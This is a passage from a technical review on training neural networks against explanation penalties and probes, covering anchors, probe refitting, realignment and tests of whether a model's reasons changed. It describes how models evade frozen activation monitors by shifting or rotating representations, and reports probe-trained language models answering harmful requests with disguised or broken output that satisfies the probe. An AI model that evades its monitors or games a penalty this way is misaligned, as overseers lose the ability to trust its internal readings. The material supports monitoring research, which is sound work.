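| Reconstruction error of an old dictionary | Usually | If it is large | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely |

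## Limiting how far the representations move

A developer who wants to keep training the whole model can add a second penalty that makes drift costly:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss + μ × distance from the old model

We call the last term an anchor. A very large μ has almost the same effect as freezing the anchored part of the network. Most anchors come from research on forgetting, where the aim is to teach a model a new task without erasing its old abilities.

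### What each anchor holds fixed

A weight anchor penalises the squared distance between the current weights and the starting ones, ‖θ − θ₀‖². An activation anchor runs each input through the current model and a frozen copy of the old one, and penalises the squared distance between the two activations, ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖². A feature anchor does the same for a few chosen features of the activation.

An output anchor compares the two models' predictions, usually with the KL divergence:

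KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to answer y, and the sum runs over all answers. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the old model gives two classes 90% and 10% and the new one gives them 60% and 40%, it is 0.9 log 1.5 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.23.

A similarity anchor preserves only the dot products between activations. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large image model, uses one to stop the features of small image patches from degrading during long training. The anchor penalises changes in the similarities between an image's patches, which leaves the features "free to move".

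The two-unit network that computes s + c from a signal s and a shortcut c shows what each anchor prevents. The explanation penalty targets the second unit, which initially carries c. The table gives each anchor's value after three ways of evading that penalty and after the intended correction, in which the output stops using the second unit. A zero means the anchor does not discourage the change. For outputs, we use the squared difference instead of the KL divergence.

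| Held fixed | Rotation by 45° | Copying c into the first unit | Uniform shift | Intended correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.34 | 2 | Above 0 | 1 |
| Outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activations | 1.17 | 1 | Above 0 | 0 |
| Similarities | 0 | 3 | Above 0, or 0 if centred | 0 |
| The second unit only | 0.59 | 0 | Above 0 if it moves that unit | 0 |

Weight and activation anchors discourage all three evasions. A similarity anchor permits rotation, for the same reason that CKA does not detect it. The similarity anchor in *DINOv3* compares patches only within a picture, so each picture could have its own rotation. No single linear probe would then work for all pictures. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that matching these similarities does not explicitly keep properties of the picture recoverable from the features.

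The output anchor is the worst choice here because it penalises the intended correction but none of the evasions. Applying it only to inputs without the shortcut would remove that penalty but still leave the evasions unpenalised.

An activation anchor also has to cover the layer the reference was fitted to. If it covers only the last layer, earlier layers can still rotate their activations as long as later layers undo the rotation.

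### How strong the anchor has to be

An anchor makes drift costly but does not forbid it. Suppose the explanation penalty on the two-unit network is so strong that the output weight on the second unit must be zero. The network can then use the shortcut only by feeding some of c into the first unit, and an activation anchor penalises this. If the first unit carries a mixture of s and c at an angle φ from pure s, the total loss is lowest when

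tan 2φ = 2/μ

The next table shows the result for four anchor strengths. The angle is between the original direction in which c moves the activation and the new one.

| μ | Shortcut's weight in the output | Angle | CKA with the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 27° | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 24° | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6° | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.6° | 1.000 |

A weak anchor has almost no effect. At μ = 10, the representation has hardly moved by any ordinary measure, yet the network keeps 11% of its reliance on the shortcut.

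The anchor's strength also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared differences over units. In the earlier example, a uniform shift disabled a probe by moving each of 4,096 units by less than 0.05. The squared distance for that shift is 9 when summed. Averaging reduces it to 0.002, so the same μ then gives almost no protection.

### Weights, activations or outputs

In a deep network, distance in weights doesn't reliably indicate distance in activations. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) point out that two very different sets of weights can produce similar outputs. They compared anchoring the weights with anchoring the activations in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They fine-tuned it on photographs of house numbers, then trained new linear probes on eight other datasets.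 Compared with probes on the original model, average accuracy was 8.7 points lower after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.1 points lower with a weight anchor and 0.3 points lower with an activation anchor. Accuracy on the house numbers was between 96.5% and 97.5% in all three cases.

The activation anchor covered several layers, because anchoring only the last one did little to prevent forgetting. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images instead, an anchor that used only those images also kept the activations for other datasets close to their old values. A developer may therefore not need extra data for the anchor. But the new probes only measure whether information survived, so an old probe could still have failed.

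Research on forgetting, however, seems to favor anchoring a model's outputs rather than its representations. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared predictors of how much a model forgets. In a small image network, the KL divergence from the old model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in activations explained at most 55%, and changes in weights at most 58%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in language models, with a correlation of 0.52.

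These studies measure performance on other tasks, which a rotation leaves intact. Harmless rotations may be one reason the distance between activations predicts forgetting so poorly. A small KL divergence therefore suggests that a model has kept its abilities, but it is weak evidence about whether an old concept direction still works.

### Keeping an old dictionary readable

The most direct evidence that an anchor can keep old directions usable comes from Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the final image activations of the original CLIP model, with a dictionary of 2,048 features, 16 of which are used for each image. They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in several ways and applied the original autoencoder to the fine-tuned models.

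In the table, unexplained variance is the dictionary's squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Feature overlap is the share of active features that were also active in the original model. The last column is the average accuracy on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renderings.

| Model | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on variants |
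|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Average of old and new weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| Activation anchor | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary did worse than predicting the average activation for every picture would have. With the activation anchor, it worked almost as well as on the original model. Because the dictionary's directions are fixed, the low unexplained variance rules out a large rotation, which the CKA of 1.00 alone would not.

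The anchor did not reduce accuracy on ImageNet, perhaps because the original CLIP already recognises many of its classes. It may hurt performance more when the original model is poor at the task. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which the original CLIP had an F1 score of only 8.7, the activation anchor scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning under familiar conditions (48.1 against 47.2) but slightly lower under shifted ones (34.7 against 35.6).

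SAE-FT, proposed by Morelli and colleagues, regularises the dictionary features instead. Its first term penalises any change in the activation that the dictionary cannot express. The second penalises activity in features that were inactive for the same picture in the original model. Features that were already active can become stronger or weaker without penalty. In one example, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT kept the "pirate ship" and "schooner" features active but made "pirate ship" the stronger one.

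On ImageNet, SAE-FT improved on the plain activation anchor by only 0.1 points. It did better on iWildCam, scoring 49.6 on familiar conditions and 38.1 on shifted ones. It is also sensitive to the dictionary, as using 32 active features instead of 16, without retuning, cut accuracy on the artistic renderings from 78.5% to 72.0%.

Letting the network change a feature's strength weakens an explanation penalty, because the network can strengthen a harmless feature that is already active whenever the shortcut is present. The two-unit network copied c into its first unit this way. Morelli and colleagues did not train against an explanation penalty, so nothing in their experiments pushed the model to hide a particular concept like this.

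### Anchoring only chosen concepts

Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, combine a limit on the weights with a feature anchor. They fine-tune models with adapters such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition ΔW to them. From an existing dictionary, they select 128 task concepts with the largest estimated effect on the task loss, and 128 others that are most active on the task's data. They then add two penalties:

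‖(I − UUᵀ)ΔW‖²_F and the average of ‖f(h) − f(h₀)‖²

The columns of U span the directions of the task concepts, so the first penalty discourages updates that move the representations in other directions. The function f measures how strongly the second group of concepts is present, and the second penalty keeps these measurements near their old values.

The first penalty is not enough on its own because concept directions overlap. Suppose the task concept has direction (1, 0) and the model reads a retained concept along (0.6, 0.8). An update that moves an activation by 2 in the task direction fully satisfies the first penalty but changes the retained concept's reading by 1.2. Kowsar and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

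They fine-tuned CLIP to recognise aircraft and then tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects on which the original model scored 78.2%. Accuracy fell to 53.1% with plain LoRA and to about 66% with either penalty alone. With both penalties, it was 72.0%, and accuracy on aircraft rose from 59.3% to 60.1%. Anchoring all the non-task concepts instead of the selected 128 gave only 66.4% on CIFAR-100. The penalties also helped a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on a trivia test fell from 61.5% to 27.6% with plain LoRA but only to 43.5% with both penalties.

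However, a shortcut in the training data that predicts the label may well have a large effect on the task loss, so the method could select it as a task concept and steer updates towards it. The developer would then have to move it to the anchored group by hand, which is possible because they can inspect the dictionary's features.

Anchoring only the shortcut's feature would keep an old probe for it working, but would not stop the network from evading the explanation penalty. In the two-unit network, copying c into the first unit leaves the second unit unchanged, so the penalty from an anchor on the second unit stays at zero while the network relies fully on the shortcut. To prevent this, the anchor has to cover every feature that could carry the shortcut, whereas Kowsar and colleagues found that anchoring a small selection worked best for preventing forgetting.

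### Fast suppression, slow drift

The faster representations move, the sooner an anchor is needed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the other half, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps.

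The behaviour changed because the gradient consistently pushed against the deleted rules, which took a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The representations changed because random noise in the updates accumulated, which took a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second. A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone also changed its behaviour first. It stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representation of French deteriorated only after that.

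Luo and colleagues also compared two additions to each training step:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ) and θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ

The first pulls the weights towards their original values, and the second is plain weight decay, which pulls them towards zero. Neither changed how quickly the behaviour disappeared. A weak pull towards the original weights delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong one prevented it. Weight decay made the loss happen sooner, after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps when the decay was strong enough. Weight decay makes pixel penalties more reliable, but a developer who uses it with an internal reference may lose the representations sooner.

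Despite these results, a concept direction may still become unreliable in the first part of training. Luo and colleagues trained a new probe at every checkpoint, so they measured when information disappeared, and a frozen probe could fail earlier. The slow drift they observed was also undirected, whereas an explanation penalty consistently pushes towards activations that satisfy it and so could move the representation on the fast timescale.

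### The anchor also protects the shortcut

When an activation anchor works, the anchored layer keeps encoding the shortcut, as a frozen layer would, so the model may start using the shortcut again if it is later trained without the explanation penalty. Luo and colleagues found that, in the artificial language, models whose representations were still intact relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a new model learned them. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) reports that when models learned several tasks in sequence, methods designed to preserve earlier knowledge also carried shortcuts from one task to the next, and the bias accumulated.

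A penalty on a probe's score conflicts with an activation anchor more directly, because it works by changing the activations themselves. In the earlier case, examples with the unwanted property score +2, the others score −2, and the probe loss is zero at −1 or below. If the groups are equal in size, moving only the first group down by 3 gives an average squared distance of 4.5, while shifting both groups down by 3 gives 9. The anchor therefore penalises both changes, but it penalises the targeted one less.

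Anchoring only the examples without the property would still penalize the shift but not the targeted change. However, the model could then represent the examples with the property in ways the old probe cannot detect.

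## Updating the reference as the model changes

A developer can let the representations change, rather than anchoring them, and repeatedly refit the reference to the model's current representation of the concept. Moving the shortcut out of the penalised direction then lowers the penalty only until the next refit, which locates the shortcut again.

### The loop

The procedure alternates between training the model and fitting the reference:

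1. Collect labelled examples with and without the concept, and set some of them aside.
2. Run the rest through the current model and fit the probe or direction on their activations.
3. Check on the examples set aside that the new reference detects the concept.
4. Hold the reference fixed and train the model on its usual loss plus the penalty, for one or more steps.
5. Return to step 2.

The two-unit network that computes s + c from a signal s and a shortcut c shows the effect of refitting the direction. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the shortcut's weight in the output is back at 0.93 after twenty steps if the direction stays fixed, but is 0.58 if the developer refits the direction before every step. The network would reach a similar weight, 0.5, with its lower layer frozen. After three steps the two runs hardly differ (0.73 with the fixed direction and 0.71 with refitting), because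 the fixed direction is still nearly up to date.

The developer also has to keep the length that each refit gives the direction v. If the code scales each new v to length 1, the network can still lower the penalty by rescaling its units, however often the developer refits.

### An image classifier where refitting hardly mattered

In *Concept Distillation*, Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023) included refitting in their training algorithm but then decided they didn't need it. Their main test was ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in the training pictures and the colours are inverted in the test pictures. An ordinary network gets almost every test picture wrong.

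The penalty is the absolute cosine between a gradient at the penalised layer and the concept direction for colour. A cosine doesn't depend on the length of either vector, but rescaling a single unit can still lower it by changing the gradient's direction. In the two-unit network, doubling the shortcut's activation and halving its output weight reduces the cosine from 0.71 to 0.45.

The gradient they use is that of a distance to class prototypes, which are typical activations for each class. They sort the activations of each class into seven clusters and measure how far a picture's activation lies from the cluster centres. These centres go out of date too, so at intervals they move each one part of the way towards its current position:

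new prototype = 0.7 × old prototype + 0.3 × current centre

Accuracy was 41.83% with moving prototypes and 40.02% with fixed ones. This 1.81-point gap is small, given that repeated runs of a closely related version varied by about 1.4 points.

Refitting the colour direction every 50, 100 or 200 steps changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points, though the direction did get slightly out of date between refits. The concept loss fell from 105.98 to 9.51 in the first 199 steps, then rose to 20.61 when Gupta and colleagues refitted the direction. So about 88% of the apparent improvement remained under the new direction. The other 12% came from the old direction being out of date, or from the normal variation between any two fits.

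They conclude that a fixed direction is good enough because training converges within two or three epochs. But both versions still misclassified more than half of the test digits, so the network apparently kept much of its reliance on colour. Refitting didn't help this penalty on this network, but that is little evidence about penalties effective enough to push the network strongly to change.

### Language models where refitting was decisive

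In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, refitting made the difference between failure and success. The main experiments used two language models that readily answer harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, and the other was Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. The loss was

average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β × KL

where zₖ is the score of probe k and h is the activation at one token of the model's answer. The KL term is an output anchor that keeps the model close to the original on ordinary requests. β was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. Nothing else in the loss discouraged harmful answers, and there were no example refusals to imitate.

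The probes learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in BeaverTails, a public dataset. The model then trained for 50 steps. At each step, it answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, the probes scored its answers at layer 19, and the loss updated LoRA adapters in every layer. The probes then either stayed frozen, continued training from their current weights (a warm start), or restarted from scratch (a fresh start).

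When the probes were frozen, their loss fell to zero, but the model's answers stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone with a harmful aim. The table gives these scores for 40 harmful requests from a separate collection. The larger detector applies sixteen linear probes to non-linear features of the activation and flags a token if any probe fires.

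| Detector | Update | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe | Warm start | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe | Fresh start | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Sixteen probes | Frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Sixteen probes | Warm start | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Sixteen probes | Fresh start | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The frozen probe failed because the activations shifted. In the Llama model, the activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together across the probe's boundary within the first five steps. A new linear probe still separated harmful from harmless answers after training, which is direct evidence that the frozen probe had become a stale reference. The new probe's AUROC was 0.87 to 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.89 for the original model, and 0.85 to 0.88 for Mistral, compared with 0.88. (AUROC is the chance that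 a probe ranks a random example with the property above a random one without it.)

Refitting probably changed the models' behaviour because shifting all activations lowers the loss only until the next refit, when the probe again separates the BeaverTails answers. The loss can stay low only if a model's own answers produce activations like those of the harmless examples, and the models apparently achieved this by writing different answers.

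The refitted probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, but the concept itself may have turned less. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes to one unchanged model, each on a different 500 examples, and found an average cosine of 0.25 between them, or an angle of about 76°. The probes in the 2026 experiments used the same examples at every refit, which removes this source of variation, but small changes in the activations can still rotate a fitted classifier a long way. The angle between the differences of group averages would have been a better measure of how far the concept turned.

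The same method made another model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. The MASK benchmark elicits a model's belief and then pressures the model to contradict it. The share of answers that did not contradict the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with the sixteen non-linear ones and 0.75 with sixteen linear ones. New probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. The honesty gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the reported checkpoints are those that scored best on the same 100 prompts. All the honesty results come from updated probes, so they don't show that updating was necessary.

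### What the models wrote instead

At the selected checkpoints, the probe-trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. The Llama model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish. Other answers, such as a script with a placeholder where the harmful code should be, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

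A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. One answer to a request for fake customer reviews was a list of ascending numbers. Mistral's score of 0.01 is therefore partly due to the model no longer writing coherently when it received a harmful request. The models still worked on ordinary tasks, since the selected checkpoints had to keep at least 95% of their original performance on three standard benchmarks. The honesty experiments produced no such broken text.

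These side effects occur because the loss specifies only what an answer should not be. Under this loss, any answer that scores below −1 is equally good, whether it is a polite refusal or a row of numbers.

An earlier workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reports the same pattern for harmfulness. Frozen probes failed because the model's representations shifted, while both kinds of refitting reduced harmful answers. Its abstract gives no figures to compare with the later ones. Its account of the side effects is milder, mentioning reinterpreted requests and cheerful changes of subject but no broken text, and it describes the loss in general performance as "modest".

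### Why the results differ

Two other studies help to explain the contrast. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on toxic internet comments with the loss

language-modelling loss + λ × probe's probability of toxicity

and kept the probe frozen. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* followed probes through the continued training of small transformers that had learned to write stories from a template.

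| Study | How training uses the reference | Model | Training length | What happened to the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Penalty on a slope | Small image network | 2–3 epochs | About as good as a refitted one |
| Wehner and Fritz | Penalty on a probability | Language model with adapters | 10,000 comments | AUROC 0.94, against 0.97 without the penalty |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes* | Penalty on a score | Language models with adapters | 50 steps | Failed within a few steps |
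| *Train the Model, Not the Reader* | Reading the activations | Small transformers | 1,500 further steps | Near chance |

The length of training matters less than it seems. If ColorMNIST has as many training images as ordinary MNIST, two or three epochs at a batch size of 32 is roughly 4,000 to 5,600 steps, about a thousand times as many steps as the frozen probe lasted in the Llama experiment.

The kind of penalty explains more, because a uniform shift can satisfy a penalty on a probe's score but not a penalty on a slope. So the change that made the frozen probes fail did not affect Gupta and colleagues' direction.

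The penalties also differed in strength. In the Llama and Mistral experiments, the probe loss was the main training pressure, opposed only by the output anchor. Wehner and Fritz's penalty could not exceed λ, which they set to 1, and it competed with a language-modelling loss that rewarded toxic text. Its effect was correspondingly small. Toxic answers rose from 22% before training to 38% without the penalty and 35% with it, a difference that comes from a single run.

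Wehner and Fritz's probe may also have been more outdated than its AUROC suggests. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when all the scores fall together. They suspect this happened, since fine-tuning seemed to lower the scores of both toxic and non-toxic examples.

The layers below the reference also matter. Gupta and colleagues penalised the second of two convolutional layers, so only two layers could change what the direction represented, whereas the probe in the Llama model sat above many adapted layers. The story-writing transformers were small and trained from scratch. Their representations were presumably still changing when the probes were fitted, which would explain why the probes failed even without a penalty acting against them.

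Even within one model, a probe can become invalid at one position in the text and stay valid at another. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. All the fine-tuning data were harmless, but 84 of the versions answered harmful requests clearly more often than before.

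At the last token of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before, even though, in the versions with weaker refusals, the activations there had moved by about half the distance between the two groups. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation in those versions fell to 38% of its original value, measured as the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A developer who can choose where to read the activations may therefore be able to avoid much of the refitting.

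### How often to refit, and on whose text

How often to refit a probe depends on how fast the model's representations drift. Under direct pressure from a score penalty, a probe can fail within five steps, so refitting after every model update is reasonable. It is also feasible in a short run. In the Llama and Mistral experiments, each refit of the single probe took 2,000 small optimisation steps, but there were only 50 model updates.

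Without direct pressure, the developer can wait longer between updates, though perhaps not much longer. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weaker refusals, the probe before the answer had lost half its separation after 25 of 200 steps. Any fixed interval is therefore a guess, and it is safer to apply the old probe to the examples set aside every few steps and refit when the average score of either group has clearly moved. For a slope penalty, the developer would instead compare the old direction with a new one.

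Warm and fresh starts gave similar results overall. In the table of harmfulness scores, the warm start did better in three of four comparisons, but the fresh start did better for Llama with one probe. A warm start takes less compute, because the first fit of the single probe took 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. For a linear probe with a standard loss, both should reach nearly the same classifier if they train long enough.

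One further test favours the warm start. The researchers took the procedure that had removed Llama's refusals and applied it to the trained models. Harmfulness scores changed by −0.03 to +0.07 for the four warm-start models but rose by 0.18 to 0.22 for three of the four fresh-start models. The reason for this difference is unclear.

Choosing the examples is harder. The BeaverTails answers stay the same throughout training, so their labels stay correct and any change in the probe's scores must come from the model. But the penalty acts on the model's own answers, which resemble the BeaverTails answers less and less as training continues. None of the labelled examples is a recipe for a "bomb dish" or an endless list of numbers, so the probe's score for such answers is an extrapolation.

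The alternative is to sample new answers from the current model and label those. Wehner and Fritz did this when they retrained probes after fine-tuning, labelling the answers with an automatic toxicity classifier. This keeps the examples relevant, but the labels include the classifier's mistakes. Toxic examples also become harder to collect as training succeeds, because the model rarely writes them. A mixture of fixed and newly sampled examples seems the best compromise, although none of these studies compares the options.

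Wehner and Fritz also tried a method that doesn't require refitting the probe. The original model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a probe scored them. They then trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring answer to the highest-scoring one. The probe reads only the original model, so training cannot make it outdated, and no gradient passes through it. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier chose the answers. But this method trains the model on what it writes, so it doesn't directly control the evidence the model uses.

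### Following the model without labels

Refitting needs labelled examples each time. Realignment needs only the old model, or its stored activations, and a set of unlabelled inputs. The developer runs the inputs through both models and fits an affine map from the new activations to the old ones:

h_old ≈ A h_new + k

The old probe, with weights w and offset b, then scores a new activation as

w·(A h_new + k) + b

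This is again a linear probe, with weights Aᵀw, so a penalty can use it like any other probe. If the model shifts all its activations, k changes to compensate, and if the model rotates them, A changes.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations fully restored the probes in all nine cases. Only three of these appear to involve a model that had trained further. The other six involve pairs of models trained from different random seeds. A rotation alone recovered about half of the loss, but this finding comes from three pairs, only one of which is a case of further training. In those three pairs, very simple corrections (rank 1 or 4) recovered almost nothing, and nearly full recovery took rank 16 to 64.

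Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested larger models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the AUROC of frozen probes by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, did so in only 2%. Realignment repaired all 111 stale cases on which Duan tried it. The frequency of these drops varied widely by concept. Fine-tuning and quantisation together caused them in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar.

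Neither study used a realigned probe as a penalty, and doing so could penalize legitimate features. Suppose the layer stops encoding the shortcut, as the developer wants, but still encodes a legitimate feature whose correlation with the shortcut is 0.5. If both have variance 1, the best map predicts the shortcut's old activation as half the legitimate feature's value. The realigned probe then responds to that feature, so the penalty discourages the model from using it. If the examples are labelled, the developer can prevent this by balancing the legitimate feature across the two groups, but unlabelled inputs have no groups to balance.

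### Training the probe and the model together

A third option is to train the probe and the model at the same time and reward the model for keeping the concept readable. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* adds small linear classifiers, called heads, to one layer and trains everything on

language-modelling loss + w × head loss

The head loss is low when the heads predict the chosen content correctly. Its gradient also reaches the model, so the model learns to store this content where the heads can read it. The heads update at every step, so they cannot fall far behind the model.

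The largest test continued the training of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with heads that predicted which of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. Newly fitted probes then detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the heads. With w = 0.1, the language-modelling loss rose by an estimated 0.010 (95% interval −0.015 to +0.034), so the true increase may be zero. With 512 words and w = 1, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20.

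The design of the targets matters. A first version with 512 words reached a low head loss by predicting that every word was absent, which is nearly always right for rare words, but new probes could read nothing extra from that model. Giving more weight to the rare positive cases solved the problem. The head loss alone would not have revealed the failure, so a developer should always check with separately fitted probes.

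Nobody seems to have combined such heads with an explanation penalty, but the two should be compatible if the penalty is on a slope. The head keeps the concept readable and supplies an up-to-date direction, while the penalty stops the output from responding to the concept. This is the intended solution in the two-unit network, where the second unit still carries c but the output does not depend on it. A penalty on the head's own score would conflict with the head's function, because that score has to be high wherever the concept is present.

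The targets have to come from outside the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also tested a loss that uses the model's own activations as the target. One network described each activation in words, another rebuilt the activation from the description, and the loss pulled the original activation towards the rebuilt one. At every strength tested, the loss removed content that probes had been able to read, and newly fitted probes couldn't recover it.

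Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the description captures only the first unit, so the activation rebuilt from it is (3, 0). The squared difference between the two is 16. The model can reduce this to zero by setting the second unit to 0, which makes the description complete by deleting the information it left out. If the model still predicts text as well as before, an ordinary performance test will miss the damage.

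Heads have to remain part of training for as long as the developer needs the content. When Pythia's training continued without them, the AUROC of new probes fell from about 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps, and after 2,000 steps it was close to that of a model that never had heads. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept the AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90.

Training against refitted probes doesn't have a permanent effect either. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama model from the sixteen-probe, warm-start run on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of the original Llama, which had its normal safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. This may be because later fine-tuning easily overrides the small adapter update that had made the model safer, but the researchers did not test this.

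### What refitting cannot repair

If the labels are wrong, every refitted probe reproduces the error. Refitting can also fail when the labels are right, because the examples may let the probe learn something simpler than the intended concept. In the recipe for a "bomb dish", a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but it may equally mean that the probe partly detects alarming words. A penalty on such a probe would discourage the word in any context, and refitting on the same examples would not change that.

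Two concepts can also coincide in the original model and separate later. Before fine-tuning, the probe that Cao and colleagues placed just before the answer flagged 97 to 99% of harmful requests from new sources, but also 47 to 83% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. It apparently tracked the model's tendency to refuse more than it tracked harm. Once a model starts to answer harmful requests, the label "harmful" no longer matches that tendency, and a refitted probe will track whatever now fits the label best.

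The examples may also differ from the cases the developer cares about, and refitting the reference to the current model does not correct this. The honesty probes were trained on models that had been instructed to deceive. On MASK, where the pressure to lie is different, even a probe fitted to the original Qwen model reached an AUROC of only 0.73. Training against such probes still improved honesty on MASK, but it could easily have failed to, given how weakly the probes tracked honesty there.

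Finally, the layer may encode the concept more weakly or not at all. In Cao and colleagues' models with weaker refusals, refitting the probe before the answer raised the separation from 38% to 67% of its original value. Refitting recovered just under half of the loss, and no linear probe they fitted recovered the rest.

A fitting procedure returns a vector even when there is nothing to find, and the penalty then pushes the model along an arbitrary direction. Gupta and colleagues guarded against this by using only directions whose classifier was right more than 70% of the time. When a fit fails such a check, the developer should switch the penalty off and find out why. The model may have dropped the concept, as intended, or moved it to another layer or into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

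## Testing whether the model's reasons changed

A low explanation loss at the end of training can mean that the model dropped the shortcut, that the reference went stale, or that the explanation covers too little of the network. To tell these apart, the developer needs tests that played no part in training. A sensible order starts with the model's behaviour and works inwards:

1. Measure accuracy on inputs where the shortcut no longer matches the label.
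2. Measure accuracy on inputs that contain only the object or only the shortcut.
3. Compute attributions with methods that training did not use.
4. Fit a new probe or direction to the finished model.
5. Repeat these tests on later checkpoints, after the penalty has ended.

### Three shortcuts and four objectives

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the first three tests on the same networks, so we can see how far the tests agree. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures, onto CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and the network has to name the item. In one version of the dataset, the shortcut is a coloured square in the upper-left corner. In another, each type of clothing tends to appear on one type of photograph, and in a third, a colour tint covers the whole picture. The shortcut matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. With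 ten classes, a random shortcut would match 10% of the time.

They trained a ResNet18 from random weights and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had already learned from ImageNet. The annotation was always the outline of the object, and they compared four ways of using it:

| Objective | What it adds to the loss |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The classification loss on a copy of the picture that shows only the object, on a plain background |
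| Uncertainty | A penalty on confident answers when a disc covers the object |
| Invariance | The share of the input gradient that falls outside the object |
| Alignment | 1 minus the cosine between the input-gradient map and the object's outline |

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) had earlier combined these four objectives to train models that answer questions about pictures. Invariance and Alignment are explanation penalties, while Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the annotation to make extra training pictures.

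### When the shortcut stops matching the label

The developer can delete the shortcut from the test pictures, reverse it so that it indicates a wrong label, or assign it at random. With random assignment, the pictures still look like the training pictures, so a drop in accuracy can't be due to unfamiliar images. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model doesn't depend much on the shortcut, whatever its explanations look like.

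In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, the two explanation penalties raised accuracy when the shortcut was random by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, while the sufficiency objective raised it by up to 4.8 points. Sufficiency helped most with the coloured square and with strongly correlated backgrounds, because isolating the object removes both, and less with the tint, which also covers the object. The uncertainty objective rarely helped, and combining all four objectives did not produce the sum of their separate benefits. The transformer showed the same pattern, though it started from higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

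Even the 1.6 points may be an overestimate. For each setting, the researchers tried five values of λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on this same test, so some of the gain may be luck.

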